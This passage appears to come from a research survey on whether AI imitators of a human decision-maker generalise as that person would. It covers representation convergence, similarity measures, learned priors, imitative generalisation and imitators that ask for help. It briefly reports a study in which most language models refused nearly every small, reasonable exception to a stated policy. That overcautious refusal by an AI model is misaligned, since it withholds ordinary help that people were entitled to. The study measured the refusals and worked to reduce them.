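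Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different models might come to have similar representations. Every extra task rules out some representations, so a model that has to do many tasks has fewer left. If there is a best representation, a bigger network is more likely to be able to express something close to it. And networks are biased towards simple functions, which would lead them to the same one of the remaining representations. This bias matters because, as Huh and colleagues point out, models can give the same outputs on their training data while representing the data differently inside.

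They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world made of separate events, where each event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one piece of text. They consider networks that learn to tell which observations occur close together in time. In the best representation for this task, the similarity of two observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a and b occur together) / (P(a) · P(b))]

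Images and texts correspond one to one with events, so these probabilities are the same for both, and a network trained on either learns the same similarities.

Real observations correspond less neatly. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions made the representations of vision and language models more similar. An insurer's files also leave out a lot if they record what the adjuster decided but not why.

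The convergence is also far from complete. Agreement between language and image models reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### Two measures of similarity

The score of 0.16 measures how much two models' nearest neighbours overlap. For each of n inputs, let N_A(i) be the k inputs that model A places closest to input i, and N_B(i) the k that model B places closest. Then

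overlap = (1/n) Σ over inputs: |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

With k = 10, a score of 0.16 means that the models share, on average, 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours.

The other common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Write one model's responses as a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each number in the representation, and subtract the mean from each column. Do the same for the other model to get Y. The linear version is

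CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of responses is just a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. If each table has only one column, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose two models each represent a claim by a single number:

| Claim | Model A | Model B |
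|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe | 0 | 0 |
| Overflowing bath | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen fire | 10 | 20 |
| Chimney fire | 11 | 21 |
| Burglary | 20 | 10 |
| Stolen bicycle | 21 | 11 |

Every claim has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 1 when k = 1. But CKA is only 0.25, because model A places fires closer than thefts to water damage, and model B does the opposite.

### Correcting for chance

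Unrelated representations can also get high similarity scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this happens more in larger networks, which could make models look as if they were converging.

Width is part of the problem, because the CKA of two unrelated representations rises with d/n, where d is the number of values in each representation and n is the number of inputs. This ratio was as high as 8 in the comparisons of language and image models. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level for k neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. Depth affects both measures, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 80-layer networks allow 6,400,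 so chance alone will produce a higher maximum in the deeper pair.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and find the score c that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. If the real score is s, the calibrated score is

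(s − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if s is below c

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and image models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but they find little evidence of convergence in the distances between inputs or in the overall arrangement. They also cite Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), among others, for the point that different measures can lead to qualitatively different conclusions.

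### Which inputs are related, and how closely

You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all n inputs using the n − 1 links with the smallest possible total length (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links the two models share. On the same 204 pairs of models, this score generally rose with model size even after calibration. It also ranked the pairs in almost the same order as neighbour overlap did (rank correlation 0.968).

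They then made both measures depend on distance. Each shared neighbour or link now counts only

w = exp(−|log(D_A / D_B)| / τ)

where D_A and D_B are the distances between the two inputs in each model, after rescaling, and a smaller τ is stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, w is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. The average neighbour score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value at these three settings, and the link score fell at a similar rate. Some fall was inevitable, because a stricter rule can only lower the score. The more informative result is that, as the rule became stricter, the scores rose less and less with model size.

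Both 2026 papers therefore find that better models increasingly share neighbours, but that their distances match much less closely. They reach different conclusions about whether any global structure converges. The spanning tree is weak evidence that it does, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. In the table of six claims, the two models' trees share three of their five links even though the models arrange fires and thefts differently, and all three shared links join a claim to its nearest neighbour. Counting only the longer links would be a better test of global agreement.

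### Before and after the decision

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models with one another. Their main comparison covers 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They split each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict from the activations, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode questions similarly but produce answers in different ways.

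This would weaken the hopeful argument, since behaviour depends on the later layers. But the figure of 0.274 is hard to reconcile with the CKA of 0.917 that the same study gives for deep layers, unless the two averages cover different layers.

Another of their results seems to contradict Huh and colleagues. Untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so training had made the models less alike. The networks' width may have inflated both figures, because the representations are thousands of numbers long and there were only 800 questions. But width can't explain why neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained networks (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435).

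Both sets of findings could be right. An untrained language model may give similar responses to texts that share words or have similar lengths, so two such models can match without having learned anything. A picture and its caption don't share such features, so an image model and a language model would have to learn something before they could match. If so, a rise in similarity between an image model and a language model is better evidence of learning than high similarity between two language models.

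More similar representations also didn't mean more correct answers. CKA was higher on questions that most models got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard questions and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs independent testing.

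They also looked for information that the models share and tested whether the models use it. A classifier trained on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly was right 66% of the time on other models. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%, so little information carried over. Deleting this information from the activations changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the answers, depending on the questions used.

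### Inside the 100 BERTs

Researchers can also test whether two models' representations are interchangeable by "stitching" the models together, running the first layers of one and passing the result to the remaining layers of the other. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, did this with some of McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERTs, which were equally accurate on held-out sentences but differed widely on sentences such as those with subject and object swapped. They stitched together pairs from the ten best and ten worst copies on that kind of test, using only ordinary sentences from the copies' training task.

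Stitching any two copies together at an early layer hardly affected accuracy. Once the first model supplied more than about three quarters of the layers, combining a good generaliser with a bad one lowered accuracy significantly, while combining two copies from the same group still barely lowered it. CKA separated the groups in the same late layers. In the paper's text, CKA is higher between the groups than within them, which would mean that copies from different groups were more alike than copies from the same group. This is probably a mistake, since everything else in the analysis suggests the opposite.

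Juneja and colleagues (2022) had already found these two groups by checking which copies lay in the same basin, a connected region of possible weights where the loss is low. One way to check is to average two models' weights in various proportions and see whether the loss stays low throughout. According to Brown and colleagues, sorting the copies by basin gives essentially the same groups as sorting them by their scores on this part of the stress test. This suggests that the copies had settled on two different strategies, although even the better group got only about half of the test sentences right.

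The analysis shows that examining models' internals can reveal differences that held-out accuracy misses, even using only familiar data. However, Brown and colleagues chose the groups by test score beforehand and did not try to sort the copies by stitching or CKA alone. All the copies also started from the same pretrained weights, so their layers were much easier to exchange than those of unrelated models. The result gives the hopeful argument little support, because the two groups had interchangeable representations through most of the network and still generalised differently.

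### Similar outputs, different representations

Two models that give nearly the same outputs may still have very different representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that compute a list of numbers f(x) for an input and another list g(y) for each possible answer, and then set

p(y | x) proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y))

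The last step of many language models has this form. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and answer, and their representations are varied enough, then f in one model is a linear transformation of f in the other. Nielsen and colleagues prove that when the probabilities are only nearly the same, f in one model can be far from any linear transformation of f in the other.

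Their construction uses models that give the right answer almost all the probability. In the table of six claims, both models might be almost sure to label a burst pipe as water damage, while model A ranks fire second and model B ranks theft second. The second-ranked answer has almost no probability, so this difference hardly affects the output. In one series of constructed pairs, making the lists g(y) longer raised the probability of the right answer and cut the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001. The correlation between their representations, after the best linear matching, stayed at or below 0.001 throughout. Such differences could matter in a new situation if a previously very unlikely answer becomes plausible.

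Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in ordinary training, using image classifiers whose representations had only two numbers. One classifier placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses, though their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18. This shows that models with similar performance can have different representations. It doesn't illustrate the theorem, because the two models' outputs were not close, with a divergence of about 1.1.

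In another of their experiments, on a small artificial task, wider networks did have more similar representations, and their outputs were also closer on a stricter measure that takes unlikely answers into account. This agrees with Huh and colleagues' suggestion that bigger networks are more likely to converge.

### Models and brains

The hopeful argument also requires people to share the representation that models are converging on. Most of the evidence comes from brain scans. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. In most of them, researchers gave people and a model the same text, speech or pictures. They then fitted a linear formula to predict brain activity from the model's activations, and measured how well the predictions correlated with the recordings.

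Several studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. But when Lin and colleagues accounted for larger models having longer representations, the advantage shrank or even reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words did almost as well as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues still judge that the evidence as a whole supports the hypothesis, though they accept that size and prediction accuracy don't fully explain the match.

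Even a much better match would be weak evidence about what a person does in a new situation. Most of these studies record people while they read, listen or watch, so they mainly test whether a model processes a story the way a brain does. Two people could have very similar brain responses to a story and still disagree about what its hero should do.

### From a shared representation to a shared decision

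Suppose that two imitators and the insurance adjuster all represent claims in exactly the same way. As in the earlier linear model, each claim becomes two numbers that are either 1 or −1: s for suddenness and r for prompt reporting. Each imitator then computes

score = u · s + v · r

and pays if the score is positive. The first has learned u = 1 and v = 0, and the second u = 0 and v = 1.

The two imitators make the same decisions on the old files, where s always equals r. Both represent each claim by the same pair (s, r), so their CKA is 1 on any varied set of claims, even one that includes late reports of sudden damage, and each claim has the same neighbours in both. But the claim from the man whose pipe burst while he was abroad has s = 1 and r = −1. The first imitator scores it 1 and pays, while the second scores it −1 and refuses.

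The hopeful argument therefore assumes, without support, that systems that share a representation will use it in the same way in a new case. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related point from the philosophy of mind. Alignment scores can show that two systems organise information in similar ways, but to know what a representation stands for, we also need to know its role in what the system does. Usama and Chang cite a stronger mathematical result by Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), which shows that similarity of representation and similarity of function can be entirely separate.

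Comparing the imitators' final scores as well as their representations would reveal the difference only if the test included a claim that they score differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that how similar two models look depends on the inputs as well as on the models. The imitators would match perfectly at every stage on ten thousand familiar claims. An insurer that thought to include late reports of sudden damage could compare the imitators' decisions without comparing their representations.

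Most of the existing evidence also comes from models that recognise or predict something in pictures or text. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly explored whether the hypothesis extends to models that predict how a situation changes after an action.

The causes Huh and colleagues propose would lead models to agree about what the world is like, because they all learn from the same world. But two adjusters can agree on every fact about a claim and still decide it differently. An imitator that represented claims exactly as they do, whether because of its size or because it was trained on their similarity judgements, would still need to learn how each of them decides.

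## Which human biases must an imitator share, and can it be given them?

How much of the adjuster's way of deciding an imitator must share depends on how much a new claim differs from the old ones. Suppose the insurer opens an office by a river and receives its first flood claim. Water filled a woman's ground floor overnight and did £60,000 of damage. She reported it three weeks later because the road was closed. The imitator could differ from the adjuster at six levels, and agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at the next. These levels and their order are the author's analysis, not an established classification.

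### One flood at six levels

The imitator has to use the features that matter to the adjuster. If it goes by the reporting date, it will refuse the claim. Suppose instead that it ignores the date, as she does, and considers whether water did the damage and whether weather caused it.

It can still disagree with her about which old claims the flood resembles. If each claim is scored 1 or 0 for water and for weather, a burst pipe is (1, 0), a gale that strips a roof is (0, 1) and the flood is (1, 1). If a learner gives water the weight a and weather the weight b, the squared distance from the flood is b to the burst pipe and a to the gale. The learner will therefore treat the flood like a burst pipe if it gives water more weight, and like a gale if it gives weather more. This affects the payment if the adjuster pays for burst pipes in full but deducts a tenth for gales.

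Suppose the adjuster and the learner both compare the flood to gales. The adjuster has paid £9,000 for £10,000 of gale damage, £18,000 for £20,000, and £36,000 for £40,000, the largest claim so far. These payments fit the rule "pay nine tenths", but they also fit "pay nine tenths, up to £36,000". For the flood, which did £60,000 of damage, the first rule gives £54,000 and the second gives £36,000. The learner therefore needs the right form of rule as well as the right cases to compare.

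Goals matter too, because the same rule can serve different ones. The adjuster may deduct a tenth to encourage people to look after their roofs or to save the company money, and either goal explains every gale payment. But no householder could have kept the river out, so an adjuster who wants to encourage upkeep would drop the deduction and pay £60,000. One who wants to save money would keep it and pay £54,000.

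Two people with the same goal may also differ on when a case is too unusual for their normal rules. The adjuster might realise she has never handled anything like the flood and ring head office, while the imitator treats it as one more weather claim. If she never had a reason to ring before, the imitator can't learn from the archive what would make her ring.

Suppose the adjuster and her imitator both refer the claim to head office, which tells them to pay in full. The adjuster might apply this ruling to all floods, or only to people cut off by a closed road. Over the next fifty floods she'll notice other things, such as how much damage raised sockets prevent, and her decisions will change. An imitator that matched her on the first flood will stop matching her unless it learns from the later ones as she does.

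The levels are not fully separate. An adjuster who cares about upkeep will look at the state of the roof, so goals also influence which features matter. Errors can also cancel out. An imitator that treats the flood like a burst pipe pays £60,000, the same amount as an adjuster who treats it like a gale but drops the deduction.

An imitator only needs to match the levels that its new cases depend on. The right features are enough to handle the claim of the man whose pipe burst while he was abroad. A £60,000 gale claim also requires the right form of rule. If the insurer wants the imitator to handle floods for years as the adjuster would, it must match all six levels.

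### Can a model copy how someone learns?

A record of a person's decisions shows how their answers changed, but gives only indirect evidence of what changed them. In 2025, Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, illustrated the problem with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself. At each move, it searches through possible continuations and uses a neural network to evaluate them. It then adjusts the network's weights based on the results, and repeats this over millions of games.

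A network can easily learn to copy AlphaZero's play at one moment by training on its moves. Byrnes asked whether a network could also copy the way AlphaZero improves. Suppose a network trains on records of AlphaZero's progress at chess, from the start to a rating of 2,500 (grandmaster level). Its weights are then frozen, and it has to continue the improvement on its own. With more self-play, AlphaZero would reach about 3,500, far above any human. Byrnes strongly expects the copy to fail, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of games' worth of weight changes without changing its own weights.

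The opposing argument is that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person must learn too. On this view, current imitators fall short because their algorithms and training records are too limited, not because they imitate. A language model could write out a chess position with an estimated value for each move, look ahead, correct the estimates and continue from there. With a chess simulator and about as many games as AlphaZero plays, a future imitator might keep improving this way.

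Byrnes accepts that imitation could in principle identify the right learning algorithm within a family that programmers had already written. But he worries that if a model's weights keep changing while it is in use, its behaviour will come to depend on whatever drives those changes. For example, a model playing Pac-Man might start by copying people who were nice to the ghosts, but it would soon stop being nice if it then trained for a high score. The reply is that the model could keep training only to match the person it imitates, including how she learns.

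In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a 2026 post, Byrnes proposes testing a language model by removing all linear algebra from its training text, then putting textbooks on the subject in its prompt. He predicts the model could not solve tricky problems that go beyond the books. Some ideas in linear algebra make sense only after others, and the model has a fixed number of layers in which to build one idea on another before it produces each token. Byrnes thinks taking notes would not help, because the model would have to read them with the same weights.

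Another participant replies that written tokens carry results from the model's last layers back to its first, so the model could write explanations that its early layers can use immediately. This participant agrees that current models are bad at this but thinks further training could improve it. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment.

If the adjuster just applies familiar ideas to floods, including a few of her rulings in the prompt might be enough to keep the imitator's rulings close to hers. The dispute matters more if she develops ideas that neither her old files nor the model's other training data contain.

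### Human judgements of similarity

Researchers have tried to give networks some human biases directly. One way to collect people's judgements of similarity is to show them three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used such choices to retrain image models. *Nature* published the work in 2025. The method has three steps:

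1. Take an image model's representation x of each picture, and learn an adjustment x′ = Wx + b from people's choices about 1,854 objects. The aim is for two pictures to have a large product x′ᵢ · x′ⱼ if people find them similar. The fit also takes into account how uncertain people are.
2. Use this adjusted model, the "teacher", to judge a large number of new picture triplets.
3. Fine-tune other image models to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

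The researchers collected new judgements from 473 people to test the results. For pictures from broadly different categories, the original models chose the same odd one out as most people 36–57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Fine-tuning raised this to 66–69%. Individual participants agreed with the majority of the others only 62% of the time, so the fine-tuned models predicted the majority's choice better than a typical person did. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours and textures, but after fine-tuning it placed them near other animals.

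The fine-tuned models also did better on other tasks. When they had only one labelled example of each class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose when the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of a category, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that models tend to misread. But these tests measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the models make the same mistakes as people.

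Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not account for context and that people differ in how they represent things. Context would matter for the flood, because the adjuster might compare it to a burst pipe when she assesses the carpet and to a gale when she considers who was to blame.

### Giving a network a prior

Training can also make a network expect certain forms of rule. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) starts with a prior over artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings, defined by combining building blocks such as "A followed by B" and "one or more copies of A". Languages with shorter definitions are more probable.

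They then drew many languages from this prior for *meta-learning*, which trains a network to learn new tasks more easily. In each round, a copy of the network trains on some strings from one language and takes a test on other strings from it. The program then adjusts the original network's starting weights θ so that the next copy would do better. If each copy takes a single training step, the update is

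θ ← θ − β · ∇ L_test(θ − α · ∇ L_train(θ))

where L is the prediction error, α and β are step sizes, and ∇ gives the direction in which changing θ increases the error fastest.

The researchers tested the network on 56 languages they had kept out of the meta-learning. It needed about as few examples as a Bayesian learner that works with explicit rules, and about a tenth as many as an ordinary network. They then trained both kinds of network on 8.5 million words parents had spoken to children. With this much data, the prior hardly affected how well the networks predicted new text. Perplexity (lower is better) was 19.67 with the prior and 19.75 without it. The difference was larger for a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text (51.2 against 57.4).

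The prior also helped with sentences that repeat a structure, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", which makes sense because "one or more copies" was one of its building blocks. When McCoy and Griffiths excluded such sentences from a grammar test, the two kinds of network scored 73.3% and 73.2%. A gap of about one point remained on a version of the test with implausible sentences. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, used the same approach to help networks learn concepts from a few examples.

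Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, dispute that the method transfers a prior. They argue that a prior should keep influencing what a learner concludes, whereas good initial weights only give it a better starting point. When they trained one of the published networks for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had, its error on the training strings fell but its error on new strings tended to rise.

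They also tested the toy language of strings with n a's followed by n b's, such as aaabbb. After 1,000 examples, with n no higher than 16, the network got a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which uses the 25 most common strings of each language. The largest n for which it predicted the end of the string correctly was 38, so it had extrapolated well beyond its examples but had not learned the Bayesian learner's rule, which works for any n.

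Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) found in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that meta-learning gave networks useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simplicity. Training on one suitable language could help as much as training on 5,000. If so, a developer who writes down a prior can't be sure the network will acquire it.

The developer also has to know which prior people have. McCoy and Griffiths note that researchers still disagree about this for language, and suggest giving different networks different priors to see which one learns most like a person. ERMI needed no handwritten prior because a language model generated its practice problems, but that only works if the generated problems are typical of real ones.

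### Reasons as well as decisions

People can explain their decisions, and their explanations may reveal goals that the decisions alone don't. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, 2025) gave 303 people in the United States ten scenarios in which following a policy might be unreasonable. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and spend no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the people who saw this price, 92% would buy it. Most language models refused nearly every exception, however small.

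The researchers then fine-tuned two models, either on people's yes/no answers or on their full explanations. The table shows the average difference between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes/no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

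GPT-4o improved more with 50 explanations per scenario than with 303 yes/no answers, though the two tests didn't cover exactly the same scenarios. Gemini did slightly better with the yes/no answers. Only GPT-4o's results support the claim in the paper's abstract that explanations are critical.

Both models also came closer to people's answers in scenarios they had not trained on. DiSorbo and colleagues checked whether the models had just learned to refuse less often, and concluded they had not. But these results come from models trained on explanations, so they don't show whether training on yes/no answers would have transferred less well. The new scenarios also had the same structure as the old ones, with a stated policy, an exception and a yes/no question. A flood would be a bigger change than this for an imitator trained on burst pipes and gales.

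An explanation helps only if it gives the real reason for a decision. If the adjuster says she makes the deduction to encourage upkeep but really makes it to save money, an imitator that learns from her explanation will pay £6,000 more for the flood than she would.

### Imitative generalisation

Paul Christiano proposed a method in which people judge possible rules as well as individual answers. Beth Barnes explains a simplified version, based on work with him at OpenAI, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Suppose the task is to identify dog breeds. In the labelled photographs, every husky is on snow, but in the unlabelled ones, some are on grass. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white pixels in the bottom half" fit the labelled photographs equally well. People prefer the first rule, but a network may not.

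The method looks for written instructions z that people find plausible and that would help them predict the known labels. It maximises

log P(z) + Σ over labelled photographs: log P(label | photograph, z)

where both probabilities represent human judgements. It works as follows:

1. People judge how plausible various instructions are, and how likely various labels are if the instructions are right. Two models train to predict these judgements. In practice, people would compare pairs of options instead of stating probabilities.
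2. A program uses the two models to search for the z with the highest total.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of instructions, people judge some of those as well, and the two models train on these judgements. Otherwise their predictions would soon be off-distribution.
4. People use the best z to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final model trains on their labels.

If people find the instructions about fluffy dogs a thousand times as plausible as the ones about white pixels, the first term is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9. The sums are equal, so the human prior determines which instructions the search selects, and it selects the ones about fluffy dogs. The final model can then label huskies on grass without extrapolating, because it has trained on photographs of that kind.

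Barnes describes the method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. One difficulty is the search, since gradient descent doesn't apply directly to text, but people could suggest instructions and a model could learn to imitate their suggestions. The text might also be too long for anyone to read, and people would then need help from other AI systems to find the relevant parts.

Barnes thinks the biggest problem is that some knowledge is hard to put into words. It is easier to teach someone to recognise a breed by showing them examples than by describing it, and it is much less clear how to explain protein folding to a person. Alternatively, z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". But a part that detects snow could carry the note "detects huskies", and the network would do just as well on the labelled photographs. People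 would have to notice from its structure that it doesn't use ears or fur.

An insurer that wanted to imitate one adjuster could use a written account of how she decides as z. She would have to judge its plausibility herself, because other people might prefer an account that is more sensible than the true one. The insurer would also need some flood claims for step 4, with or without decisions attached. If it had none, the final model would still have to extrapolate when the first flood claim arrived, but a person could read z and apply it to the claim.

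## Can an imitator tell when its data do not decide?

If an insurer can't give its imitator the adjuster's biases, the imitator could instead keep several rules that fit her files, check whether they agree about each new claim, and ask her when they don't. It would ask about the man whose pipe burst while he was abroad, because the date rule and the suddenness rule give different answers to his claim.

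### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, worked this idea out in full. Their imitator starts with a collection of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts, and ignores its own actions as evidence. Each decision has four steps:

1. Rank the models by their current weight.
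2. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The developer chooses α, a small number, in advance.
3. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. The imitator takes the action with that probability.
4. If the kept models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

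Suppose there are three candidate models of the adjuster, and they make these predictions about the man with the burst pipe:

| Candidate model | Weight | Weight as a share of the total so far | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0.80 | 0.80/0.80 = 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Suddenness rule | 0.19 | 0.19/0.99 = 0.19 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Refuse anyone who was away | 0.01 | 0.01/1.00 = 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

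With α = 0.05, the imitator keeps the first two. Their lowest probabilities are 0.2 for paying and 0.1 for refusing, so the imitator takes each action with that probability and asks with the remaining probability of 0.7.

If the adjuster follows the suddenness rule, the imitator is no more likely to take either action on its own than she would be, because her rule is one of the models that set the minimum. Including the times the imitator asks, the man's chance of a refusal is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 17%, compared with 10% if she had handled the claim herself.

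Her answers also change the weights. If she pays three such claimants in a row, the date rule's weight falls to 0.044. That is below the threshold, so the imitator drops the rule and stops asking about claims like these.

The imitator asks only when it is unsure how likely the person it imitates is to take each action. If every kept model predicted that she would pay half the time, the probabilities would add up to 1, and the imitator would choose at random whether to pay, as she does, instead of asking.

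### What the proofs guarantee

The guarantees require one of the candidates to be exactly right about the demonstrator and to have a prior weight w greater than α. The imitator then keeps this true model for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If the weights in the table are the prior and the suddenness rule is true, this bound is 74% with α = 0.05 and 99% with α = 0.0019. With α = 0.25, the imitator would keep only the date rule. It would refuse most people like the traveller and never ask, so it would never find out that it was wrong.

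As long as the imitator keeps the true model, its decisions converge to the demonstrator's. Requests for help also become rare. If qₜ is the probability of asking at step t and there are A possible actions, then

expected value of Σ qₜ³ ≤ A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, though the imitator may never stop asking altogether.

A further result limits how likely an event can become when the imitator acts, if that event would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time. The limit applies while the true model is kept. It also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, so it would not hold if people filed different claims once they knew a machine was deciding. Unlike earlier theory, the result doesn't assume that the imitator can start afresh after a mistake.

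These limits are extremely loose. In the example, the limit on the sum is about 2.2 million with α = 0.05 and about 40 billion with α = 0.0019. Over 1,000 decisions with α = 0.05, the limit on unlikely events drops below 1 only if the adjuster's own chance of causing the event is one in a number thousands of digits long.

The imitator can do much better than its guarantees. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left. The bound on the sum was over 10⁴⁴. But the true model was among the candidates, and only three clients ever needed a recommendation.

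For a real person, the true model will almost never be among the candidates, and the developer has to guess its weight to choose α. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda name these as the main weaknesses of their results. A very small α is safer, but it makes the imitator keep more models. If every action has probability zero under at least one of those models, the imitator asks every time.

In the later paper that describes the switching rule, Cohen and colleagues recommend this imitator as a remedy. If α is small enough, the imitator keeps a program that changes its predictions at the first flood. When a flood claim arrives, that program disagrees with the others, so the imitator asks. But the exact method is intractable, and they know of no leading language model trained this way. A developer could approximate it with an ensemble (a group of models whose answers can be compared). Cohen and colleagues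 are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

### Copying the brake light

An imitator can also keep several hypotheses about which inputs matter to the demonstrator. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from pictures that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the light, but when the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. An identical network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road, and drives better.

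They cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. An imitator that also received the car's recent path had a lower error on held-out driving than one that did not (0.83 against 0.99), but it had more collisions when it drove (6.5 against 3.4 on average). The number of collisions varied widely, but two other measures of driving were also worse.

To find the right inputs, de Haan and colleagues train one network on randomly chosen subsets of the inputs and tell it which ones it has. The network can then act on any hypothesis about what the demonstrator responds to. There are two ways to choose between the hypotheses:

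- The program can ask the expert what to do in the situations where the hypotheses disagree most.
- It can try the hypotheses out in the environment and see which ones earn the most reward.

They tested this on two simple control tasks and on Atari games, adding the demonstrator's previous action to the inputs as a misleading clue. On the control tasks, both methods identified the true causes. Asking about disagreements took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about situations the imitator reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of answers on one task and tens of thousands on the other to earn similar rewards. On the Atari games, trials helped but asking the expert did not.

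Trials depend on a reward, so they show which hypothesis works best, but the demonstrator may follow a different one. An insurer that tried both rules might learn which one saves more money, but it still wouldn't know which one its adjuster uses.

The method also needs inputs that separate the causes from the misleading clues. When the researchers mixed the inputs of one control task together, both methods earned less reward. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and that the tests used simplified environments with a deliberately added clue. Its own method deals only with imitators that copy the previous action, so it can learn from recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) change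 the starting state instead of asking an expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input the expert responds to.

### Training candidates to disagree

All these methods need the right hypothesis to be among the candidates. Networks trained separately may not include it, because they can all learn the same easy cue, as when all eight networks relied on the handwritten digit. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) therefore trains the candidates to differ on new inputs.

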